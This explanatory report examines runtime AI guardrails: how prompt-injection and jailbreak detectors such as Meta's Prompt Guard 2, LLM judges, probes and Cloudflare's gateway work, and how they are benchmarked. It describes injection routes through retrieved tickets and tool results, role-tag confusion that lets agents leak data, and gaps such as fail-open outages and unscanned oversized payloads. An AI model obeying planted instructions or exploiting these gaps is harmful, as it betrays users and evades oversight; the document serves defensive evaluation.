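# Runtime AI firewalls and guardrails: what they block, where they are deployed, and their limits

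## What a runtime guardrail inspects and where it can sit

A runtime guardrail checks a language model's inputs, outputs or planned actions while the model is in use, and blocks, alters or reports anything that breaks a policy. Vendors tend to call it an "AI firewall" when they sell it as a security product that sits in the path of the traffic. Training also makes a model refuse some requests, but it ends before customers start using the model. A guardrail is separate software, so the company running an application can add it, tune it or switch it off without changing the model.

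Every guardrail contains a detector, which decides whether a text is acceptable. The detector may be a list of rules, a small classifier, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. It may also be an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to judge whether a text or action breaks the policy.

### Instructions and data in one stream

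A large language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the application has fetched as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older website weakness in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command in the database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He expects that developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

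Model developers wrap each part of the input in tags that name its role, such as system, user or tool output. They train the model to give system text more authority than user text and to treat tool output as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those tags affect a model's internal representation of roles. They trained probes on passages that were identical except for their role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The internal representation followed the style of the writing and depended very little on the tags. With the correct tags, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every tag removed. With the whole conversation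 wrapped in user tags, it was 85%, and the probes gave the same text a 2% probability of being user text.

That result comes from one conversation in one model, although the team found the same pattern in others. The measure also tracks real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where they showed the most. Training still gives some protection. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary command in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0 to 2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b obeyed it in 26%. A better-disguised version succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts, even though the attacker had no access to the model's weights and no chance to refine the attempt.

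Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if it arrives as the user's message, and indirect if the attacker leaves it in content that the model will read later. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A user who types a jailbreak is attacking the developer's policy, whereas an indirect injection often harms the user.

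Sources define "prompt injection" differently. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them different techniques whose names people often swap. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses an even narrower definition, in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, plants the instructions. This excludes most of what others call direct injection. OWASP's own definition has also changed. According to SC Media, it stayed close to jailbreaks in 2023 and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection by 2025. A product page that promises to block "prompt injection" could therefore mean any of these, and a buyer who worries about poisoned documents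 may get little from a filter tuned on chat messages.

Prompt injection has topped OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications in three consecutive editions, most recently in August 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' fears at least as much as recorded damage.

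### A support assistant and its five messages

Take a company that runs a customer-support assistant. The assistant retrieves documents (help pages, order records, past tickets) and it can send email. One exchange with a customer involves five messages:

1. User to application. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived.
2. Application to model. The application adds its own instructions and the text it has retrieved, and sends the whole package to the model.
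3. The model's tool call. A tool call is a model's request that software carry out an action. Here the model asks the application to email the delivery company.
4. Tool result to model. The application reports that the email went out and passes on the delivery company's automatic reply.
5. Answer to user. The model writes to the customer, and the application delivers the text.

A direct injection or a jailbreak arrives in message 1. An indirect injection arrives in message 2, perhaps in an old ticket that a stranger wrote, or in the outside reply in message 4. The damage occurs in message 3, if the assistant emails customer records to the wrong person, or in message 5, if it tells the customer something false or dangerous. A filter that reads only message 1 cannot catch an indirect injection, because the customer's question about the parcel is harmless.

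OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar case, a support agent who can issue refunds and gift cards and must expect some customers to lie. The employer caps refunds rather than relying on the agent to spot every lie. Borrowing terms from older security work, OpenAI says an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. At the support desk, the old ticket is a source and the email tool is a sink. David C likewise advises developers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do whatever the assistant's tools can do.

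### What the filters look for

Vendors advertise similar protections. Akamai says its *Firewall for AI* blocks prompt injection and jailbreaks in inputs, and toxic content, sensitive data leaks and prohibited topics in outputs. TrueFoundry's *Cisco AI Defense* describes four categories of rules: security, safety, privacy and relevance. In practice, these items differ in whether the unwanted text has a fixed form that a rule can match, or whether recognizing it requires understanding what it means.

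| Content | Example at the support desk | How a filter can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An old ticket with orders addressed to the assistant | By meaning |
| Jailbreak | A customer coaxing the assistant towards weapon instructions | By meaning |
| Harmful content | An abusive or dangerous answer | By meaning, though a word list catches some slurs |
| Personal data and secrets | Another customer's card number in an answer | Mostly by fixed form |
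| Off-topic requests | A question about where to invest savings | By meaning |

Card numbers, passport numbers, phone numbers and licence keys follow patterns, so a regular expression (a formula for matching strings of characters) finds them with little computation and gives the same result each time. Knovvu, a platform for virtual agents, lets administrators add patterns for their own customer numbers, or lists of sensitive names. Regular expressions miss personal data that follows no pattern, such as a sentence describing a customer's illness. Cisco's *Does Your SSE Understand User Intent* therefore presents intent-based guardrails as a complement to the company's pattern matching.

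Off-topic rules depend almost entirely on meaning. Cisco gives the example of a retail bank whose assistant should explain how a 401(k) pension account works but may not be allowed to tell a customer to move savings into index funds. The two topics share most of their vocabulary, but US financial regulators treat general information differently from personal investment advice.

R.ules do badly at detecting injection. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a detector made of keywords and regular expressions alongside seven learned ones. The rule-based detector caught 3.5% of the injections in the main test set. It raised no false alarms on the ordinary text in that set, but it flagged 337 (22.9%) of the 1,472 prompts in a collection of harmless prompts about security topics. David C warns against block-lists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

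A learned detector can partly judge what a text means, not just which words it contains, but this too has limits. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that fully developed injections usually get past an "AI firewall" that classifies inputs as malicious or ordinary, because the task has become as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, a support desk document that tells staff to forward complaints to a certain address might be company procedure or an attack, and a detector can't tell which from the wording alone.

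### Where the filter sits

A filter's position in the traffic determines which of the five messages it can read and whether it can stop them. Product names are a poor guide to what a filter can do, because the same product can be deployed in different positions. Akamai sells its firewall both at the edge of its network and as an interface that an application calls. Cisco applies AI Defense guardrails in at least two ways. Cisco's *Set up Runtime for Protection via Multicloud Defense* describes a gateway that intercepts prompts and responses and can block them. In Cisco's *AI Defense Inspection API*, the application instead sends each text to Cisco for a verdict and then decides what to do. Six terms describe the possible positions.

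An inline filter sits in the traffic path, so each message waits while the filter checks it, and the filter can block it. This adds delay and another component that can fail. An inline filter can also run without blocking anything. Cisco's *Tuning*, a guide to its DefenseClaw software, recommends starting in an "observe" mode that only records alerts.

An out-of-band filter inspects a copy or a log of the traffic, so it adds no delay but cannot stop the message it inspects. It is useful for alerting staff, investigating incidents, and stopping whatever the attacker tries next.

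An application programming interface (API) lets programs call each other. An API gateway is a general proxy that sits in front of a service and handles identity, rate limits and routing for every kind of request. The operator adds any prompt check separately.

An AI gateway is a proxy between applications and model providers. It recognizes prompts, tokens, models and tool calls, so an operator can write policies about them directly. The detector can run outside the gateway. In the setup TrueFoundry documents, the gateway sends each guarded request to Cisco's inspection service and enforces the service's decision.

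A filter fails open if traffic goes through when the filter does not respond. Customers notice nothing during a filter outage, but the assistant runs unchecked until the filter recovers. Anyone who can overload the filter can therefore bypass it.

A filter fails closed if the system blocks traffic whenever the filter does not respond. No message gets through uninspected, but a fault in the filter shuts down the whole support desk.

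The two most important positions for a filter are between the user and the application, and between the application and the model. A filter in the first position reads only messages 1 and 5. It doesn't receive the retrieved ticket or the email request, because both are sent on the other side of the application. A filter in the second position reads messages 2, 3 and 4, and also the model's answer before the application delivers it as message 5. An application that calls an inspection service can submit any of the five messages, but only at the points where its developer added a call.

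### Thresholds, false alarms and base rates

Most learned detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate. The detection rate, which papers also call recall or the true-positive rate, is one minus the miss rate.

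A detector's miss rate and false-positive rate are only meaningful together. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, tested nine detectors on four tasks with synthetic data. On all four tasks, two detectors missed no attacks because they flagged every text, and two others raised no false alarms because they flagged nothing. Results for the other five varied by task. PIShield, for example, had no false positives on any task, but its miss rate ranged from 13% on code review to 85% on email summaries. These tests used only one attack style, so the results don't rank the detectors, but a vendor's single accuracy figure could hide any of these problems.

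Even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can be hard to use, because attacks are rare. Suppose the support assistant handles 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
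| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can be calculated from the share of attacks in the traffic (p), the detection rate (d) and the false-positive rate (f).

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With p at one in ten thousand, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would catch only one more attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in ten thousand.

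Other calculations show the same effect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers 100,000 hypothetical interactions with a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless traffic. The defence's precision is 47.6% if 1% of the interactions are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are. In the last case, it stops 9 attacks and interferes with about 1,000 harmless interactions. Shire and Kim did the calculation for a detector they had trained, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa. Its precision was 89.3% with nine harmless prompts to every injection and 7.0% with 999.

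*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of what the filter inspects. For the support assistant, that might mean screening only emails to addresses outside the company. A false alarm is less disruptive if it leads to a request for confirmation than if it ends the conversation.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve many tool results, and each could be wrongly flagged. At a 1% false-positive rate, a task that reads 20 harmless results has an 18% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, therefore measures the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output. It also reports how many attacks each detector catches when its false-positive rate is held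 to 1%. The researchers set the threshold for that rate on the same harmless texts they then tested. They note that this favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

In practice, false positives cluster on particular kinds of harmless text, and therefore on particular users, such as a support desk whose help pages are mostly instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured a false-positive rate of 5.7% for its full set of defences, about one legitimate retrieval in 18, and found that most of the flagged texts contained language that looks like instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

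Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would fix this and did not find one. Their DeBERTa detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on held-out test data, but it still flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts drawn from public collections. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 with five separately trained copies of the detector. At thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the false-positive rate on those prompts averaged 22.6% at best. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem because the detector gave many harmless prompts high scores. In the copy they examined, about a third of a wider set of harmless security-related prompts, including some written for the benchmark, scored 0.9 or higher. These stress tests do not estimate the error rate on ordinary traffic, but ordinary users can send similar prompts. For example, a customer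 might ask the support desk whether a strange email is a phishing attempt, and would get no answer from the model if the filter blocked the question.

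## Meta's Prompt Guard 2: how a small injection detector works

Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small text classifiers that Meta publishes for developers to download and run in front of their own language models. The larger one has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and the smaller one has 22 million, while gpt-oss-20b, the model in the role-tag experiments, has about 20 billion. Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, documents both versions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents the detector as one part of an open-source set of guardrails that Meta uses in production.

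Both versions classify text as "benign" or "malicious". Text counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override instructions that the model has already received, regardless of whether the request is harmful or the attack would work. A customer's blunt request to the support assistant for weapon instructions is therefore outside the detector's scope. An old ticket that politely asks for copies of all complaints to go to an outside address is quite possibly outside it too. Prompt Guard 1 had a separate "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, the remaining patterns are mostly explicit and repetitive, which makes them easier for a pattern-based detector to find.

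### From text to score

The detector first splits the text into tokens. Odd spacing or broken-up words can produce tokens unlike those in its training data, so Meta modified the tokenizer to resist this manipulation.

The model accepts at most 512 tokens, a little under 400 English words. For longer text, Meta advises developers to split it into segments and scan them in parallel. If the support assistant retrieves a ticket history of 5,000 tokens, the application has to split it into ten segments and treat the whole history as suspect if any segment is flagged. False alarms add up across segments, as they do across an agent's tool results. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of being flagged, ten of them have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The model also scans each segment without the context in the others.

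An encoder then processes the segment. Prompt Guard 2 uses versions of DeBERTa, a family of open models from Microsoft. An encoder takes in all the tokens together and represents each one as a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it, so "ignore" in "please ignore my first email" gets different numbers from "ignore" in an attack. It writes no text, which is one reason it can be small and fast. A final layer reduces these lists to two numbers, one for each label. If *b* is the output for "benign" and *m* the output for "malicious", the usual conversion to a score is:

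score = e^m / (e^b + e^m)

The score runs from 0 to 1. In the example in Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions scores 1.000. The sample code on the model card picks the label with the larger output, which is the same as a threshold of 0.5, but developers can set a different one.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier findings that modern neural networks are systematically overconfident. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten such texts are attacks, and a threshold that looks strict may not be.

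Meta tried to reduce this problem in training. The training data combined harmless web text and ordinary prompts with known attacks, synthetic injections, and attacks from tests of earlier versions. The standard cross-entropy loss penalizes the model for giving the correct label a low probability. Meta added a second penalty based on "energy", a quantity calculated from the model's two outputs that becomes strongly negative when either output is large. This penalty applies to harmless examples whose energy is too negative. It discourages the model from fitting the harmless training texts too closely, which would make it less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of harmless text.

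### Meta's own measurements

Meta tested the models on a private benchmark built from datasets not used in training. The table reports AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 1 means every attack scores above every harmless text, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | AUC, English | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, English | AUC, multilingual | Time for 512 tokens |
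|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks in use. Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.987, but at a 1% false-positive rate it missed almost four attacks in five. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that flag too much harmless text to be usable. A few harmless texts with very high scores barely change the AUC, but they force the operator to set the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

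The smaller model is almost five times as fast, but its detection rate in English is about nine percentage points lower. It does worse in other languages because its base model had no multilingual training. The timings come from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Meta also ran the detectors in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to carry out tasks while encountering instructions planted to divert it. Meta compared the detectors at thresholds where false alarms reduced the agent's performance on legitimate tasks by 3%. At those thresholds, the 86M model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22M model 78.4%, compared with 67.6% for Prompt Guard 1. Two other open detectors of similar design, from ProtectAI and Deepset, prevented only 22.2% and 13.5%. Attack success rates can't be calculated from these figures alone, because they also depend on how often the agent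 would obey injections with no detector, which Ye and colleagues found varied widely between models.

### Rules, judges and probes

LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2, its small classifier, with two other kinds of detector. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that reads a review page containing a prompt injection. If Prompt Guard 2 flags the page, the framework removes it before the agent can use it. If Prompt Guard 2 misses it, AlignmentCheck, an experimental LLM judge, examines the agent's reasoning and stops the agent when its goal moves away from planning a trip. The third component, CodeShield, applies fixed rules to code the model writes.

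Rules match characters or syntax and need very little computation. They work well for CodeShield because an insecure database query has a recognizable form in each of the eight programming languages CodeShield covers, but they work poorly against injections, as Shire and Kim's test showed.

An LLM judge can read a whole conversation and a written policy, and the operator can change the policy by editing the judge's prompt. However, every check requires a language-model call. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, measured that overhead at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They wanted a filter fast enough for live public-service chatbots, and tested candidates on 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless messages picked by hand from real chatbot traffic, including complex instructions that resemble attacks. The other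 159 were attacks that a language model had generated and refined against the chatbots.

Their judge follows a fixed procedure. It removes any fictional, academic or technical framing to find the core request, then assigns a category and a level of harm. It must then argue against its own draft verdict before giving a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence, which the software converts to a score between 0 and 1. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5.

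| Detector | Design | Delay | Attacks caught, of 159 | False alarms, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Encoder | 0.04 s | 25 | 37 |
| ProtectAI | Encoder | 0.04 s | 63 | 133 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Language model fine-tuned for safety | 1.00 s | 86 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Language model fine-tuned for safety | 0.53 s | 117 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | LLM judge | 1.52 s | 138 | 30 |
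| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 2.02 s | 146 | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | LLM judge | 4.04 s | 125 | 3 |

Prompt Guard and the Gemini 3 Flash judge raised the same number of false alarms, but the judge caught almost six times as many attacks and took fifty times as long. The response times are only roughly comparable, because the two encoders and Qwen3Guard ran on a local Apple M2 chip while gpt-oss-safeguard ran on a commercial service. GovTech put Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite into production.

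The comparison also favours the judges because many of the attacks relied on invented emergencies, fictional settings or claims of special authority, without an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Prompt Guard's definition doesn't cover those attacks, whereas the judge's prompt includes an instruction to strip away fictional framing. Le and colleagues wrote that prompt and tested it on their own private dataset.

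Some of their results apply to judges more generally. Every model they tried scored higher on F1 with their structured prompt than with the jailbreak prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks for a verdict more directly. Reasoning at length before answering didn't improve any model's F1. Combining judges helped in a few cases, by at most 0.024 for a pair, but every combination of four did worse than its best trio. The judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same text, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

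Attacks made up 17% of this test set. If one request in ten thousand were an attack, the Flash-Lite judge's precision would fall from 82% to about 0.2% at the same error rates. But its false-positive rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose some of the harmless prompts for their difficulty.

A probe adds very little computation when it uses activations that the application's own model has already produced. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial APIs don't provide. One alternative is to run a smaller open model alongside the main one to supply the activations, but this requires the extra computation of running a second model.

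### Testing on a dataset the detector has never seen

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, used probes to study how well detectors handle unfamiliar text. He gathered 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary prompts and emails. His main probe was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, applied to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

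Researchers usually test a detector by pooling their datasets, training on most of the texts and testing on the rest. Suppose there are three datasets: harmless office emails, jailbreaks written as role-play, and emails with hidden instructions. The detector trains on some texts from all three. If every email in the third dataset has the same unusual layout, the detector can learn that the layout means "malicious" and score almost perfectly without learning anything about hidden instructions.

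In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the detector trains on the first two datasets and is tested on the third. If it has learned only that emails are harmless and role-play is malicious, it misses every injected email. The researcher then repeats the process, leaving out each of the other datasets in turn. The shortcut is especially easy to learn in Fomin's collection because many of its datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector that recognizes the dataset can label the prompt correctly.

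In the usual test, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left whole datasets out of training, it fell to 0.912. The AUC of probes on three other models from two other developers fell by 0.080 to 0.165. The size of the fall depended heavily on the dataset. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The choice of model mattered just as much. Probes trained without InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, caught 98.9% of its injections using Llama-3.1-8B and none using Qwen-3.5-2B.

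The false alarm rate also varied by dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one unfamiliar dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another, which came from the energy company Enron. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a threshold tuned on one kind of text may not suit another.

Fomin then looked for the cause of the drop. A classifier given the same activations identified which of 18 datasets a text came from 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing, so the activations clearly contained the information needed for a shortcut. He also trained a second detector on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features. Of the 50 features with the most weight, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed direction when he left out one of the datasets. But removing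 those 14 changed the AUC by only about 0.001, because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. He tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

Fomin also tested several existing detectors without retraining them. On the main collection, ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless texts and caught only 8.0% of indirect injections, though it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract the password. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. That would explain its poor result in AgentDojo, where interference with legitimate work is limited to 3%.

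He tested Llama-3.1-8B as an LLM judge on a smaller set of 10,054 prompts, containing indirect injections and harmless text, and changed only the wording of the judge's prompt. A basic prompt caught 11.0% of the injections with 1.4% false positives. Adding three worked examples raised these figures to 46.0% and 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised them to 93.0% and 18.9%, and that version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning failed completely on the attacks because the model reached its length limit before giving a verdict. The larger models at GovTech did much better than this small judge, but the "LLM judge" in a product description could perform like any of these.

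In Fomin's detailed results, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections while flagging 0.4% of harmless text. The probe caught 20.5% with its threshold set to give the same false-positive rate, and 66.7% at a false-positive rate of 6.8%. These results conflict with his summary, which states that probes do better than Prompt Guard 2 on these injections at the same false-positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 couldn't be tested on InjecAgent because it can't represent the definitions of an agent's tools.

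### One detector, three sets of results

Tests by three different teams put Prompt Guard 2's detection rate anywhere from 15.7% to 100%, depending on the attacks.

| Tested by | Attacks | Caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Jailbreaks in a private English benchmark | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| Fomin | Jailbreaks in public datasets | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Fomin | Indirect injections in public datasets | 37.3% | 0.4% |
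| Fomin | Attempts to extract a secret password | 100% | 0.4% |
| Le and colleagues | Generated attacks on public-service chatbots | 15.7% | 4.8% |

Meta chose the threshold that gave 1% false positives on its own benchmark. GovTech used a threshold of 0.5 and got almost 5% on its harder harmless prompts. The teams probably differed more in what they counted as an attack. Meta's test attacks are the closest to the explicit overrides that the detector is designed to detect, and GovTech's are the furthest from them. Fomin's figures may be too favourable, because Meta trained the detector partly on open-source attack datasets that the model card doesn't list, and these could include some of Fomin's test texts.

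Akinrele and Gowda also found that results depended on the test. They trained several kinds of detector, and none came first in every test. Encoders did best overall, both on texts like their training data and on the main set of unfamiliar texts. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, a much simpler model based on word patterns remained competitive. Adding hand-designed signals, such as attempts to redefine the model's role, helped slightly in some tests and improved detection at low false-positive rates in the harder ones.

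They also argue that researchers should compare detectors at a fixed, low false-positive rate as well as by AUC. Like Prompt Guard 1, a detector can score most attacks above most harmless texts and still miss many attacks when the threshold is high enough to keep false positives tolerable for a business.

### How fast current guards are

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, September 2026) compares compact guards, including one the team built. No one outside the team has reproduced the results. The main table covers 15 guards with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and doesn't include Prompt Guard 2.

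Median delay ranged from 14.3 ms for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the testers' own model, to 243 ms for an 8-billion-parameter guard from Nvidia. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has 0.6 billion parameters and answers with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". Size was a poor guide to speed, since a guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 ms while another with 0.6 billion took 37.2 ms. Speed also depends on the software that runs the model. The same HiveTraceGuard-Pro weights took 32.8 ms under a different configuration, more than twice as long. All the tests sent one request at a time, so they don't show how long a message would wait on a busy service.

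These delays are much shorter than those of the GovTech judges. If a support assistant takes several seconds to answer, users would hardly notice an extra 15 or even 100 ms. But a judge that adds 1.5 seconds to each tool result would delay an agent that reads 20 results by half a minute. A system can also run a fast detector on everything and send only the doubtful cases to a slower judge.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian injection set, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data, and Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating the figure as independent evidence. The model flagged 4.3% of harmless replies in a Russian set used during development, but 40 of 71 (56.3%) in another set held back until the model was final. The second sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval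 is 44.8%. The style of the held-back replies most likely explains the difference, because many were role-play written in response to jailbreak attempts.

### What a published accuracy figure predicts

A published detection rate is most useful for comparing detectors that one team has run on the same texts at the same false-positive rate. It also gives some idea of how a detector set to the same threshold will handle attacks and harmless text that closely resemble the test set. It is a poor guide to traffic that differs in topic, language, format or type of attack. Even leave-one-dataset-out results depend on which datasets the researcher collected, so they could understate or overstate how well a detector would work at a particular company.

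The company can measure the false-positive rate itself, because almost all of its traffic is harmless. It can run the detector without blocking anything and have staff review the flagged messages. Confirming a very low rate takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The support assistant with 100 attacks in a million requests needed a rate of about 0.01% for half its alarms to be real. Confirming that would take about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. If a detector had flagged none of GovTech's 770 harmless messages, its true rate could still have been as high as 0.4%.

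Detection is harder to measure, because a company sees few real attacks and the detector may already have trained on the public ones. Small samples add uncertainty. The Flash-Lite judge caught 138 of 159 attacks, which is consistent with a true rate from 81% to 91%, and that range applies only to attacks of the same kind. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on examples from the application that will use it. The company would then need to test it on entire sources of text excluded from the training data, such as one year's tickets or one partner's emails. None of these tests covers an attacker who keeps changing the text until it gets past the detector, and Meta lists this kind of attack among the model's limitations.

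## Cloudflare and Apigee: screening at the API gateway

Many companies already route their web traffic through a proxy that checks it for attacks, and some proxy vendors now offer prompt checks at the same point. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest such networks, sells its prompt check as part of its web application firewall (WAF), a rule system that blocks suspicious web requests. The public beta, called Firewall for AI, at first only found applications that use language models and detected personal data in prompts (Cloudflare, 2025). The product went on general sale in March 2026 as AI Security for Apps.

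Suppose the company puts its support assistant behind Cloudflare. A customer's message about a missing parcel then goes first to a nearby Cloudflare data centre. Cloudflare forwards it to the company's server unless a firewall rule blocks it.

### Finding the applications that use a model

A large website has many endpoints (addresses that accept requests), and its security staff may not know which of them lead to a language model. Their names are an unreliable guide, because a product search or property valuation tool may use a model without looking like a chat. Cloudflare therefore looks at how each endpoint behaves, including its response time and data rate. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, most language-model endpoints take more than a second to respond, while most others take less, and 80% of language-model endpoints send data at under 4 KB per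 second. Some other services, such as device health checks and QR code generators, are just as slow, so Cloudflare filters out the patterns it recognises. The method needs a fair amount of real traffic, so it can take a while to find a new assistant.

Cloudflare scans only endpoints labelled "cf-llm". The reference architecture describes this labelling as automatic, but Cloudflare's *Get started with AI Security for Apps* tells administrators to save each discovered endpoint and add the label themselves. They can also add endpoints that discovery missed. A company should check its labels either way, because an unlabelled assistant gets no prompt screening, whatever its rules. Discovery is free on every plan, but Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* lists the detectors as a paid extra for Enterprise customers.

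### Extracting the prompt

A chat page usually sends its messages as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Cloudflare scans only requests that declare this format, so it does not scan a document that a customer uploads in another format.

The prompt is only one field in the request, and its location varies by application. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), the software first checks the locations that the major model providers use. For OpenAI and most others, that is the content of every message in a list. If no known pattern fits, Cloudflare runs its detectors on the entire request body. This avoids missing the prompt but causes false alarms. In Cloudflare's example, a field holding the customer's name might trigger the personal-data detector even though the application never passes the name to the model.

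The firewall also limits how much of a request it reads. Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) lists the limits as 128 KB for Enterprise plans, 8 KB for Pro and Business plans, and 1 MB for free plans. Cloudflare had tried to raise every plan to 1 MB, but reading more of each request caused a surge of false positives in two standard rule sets. It reversed the change for paying customers, who can still ask for the higher limit.

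These limits apply to the firewall in general. If the AI detectors share the Enterprise limit, they scan up to about 30,000 tokens of English, which is enough for a complaint about a parcel but not for a very long pasted document. When a request exceeds the limit, the application still receives all of it, including the unscanned part. The firewall marks the request as truncated, so an administrator can write a rule to block it.

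### Scoring the request

Cloudflare uses Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe topics. This open model from Meta sorts prompts into 13 categories, such as violent crime and hate. Cloudflare runs its detectors in parallel, so the delay depends on the slowest one. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, describe a hard limit of two seconds for each analysis, after which Cloudflare uses the results it already has.

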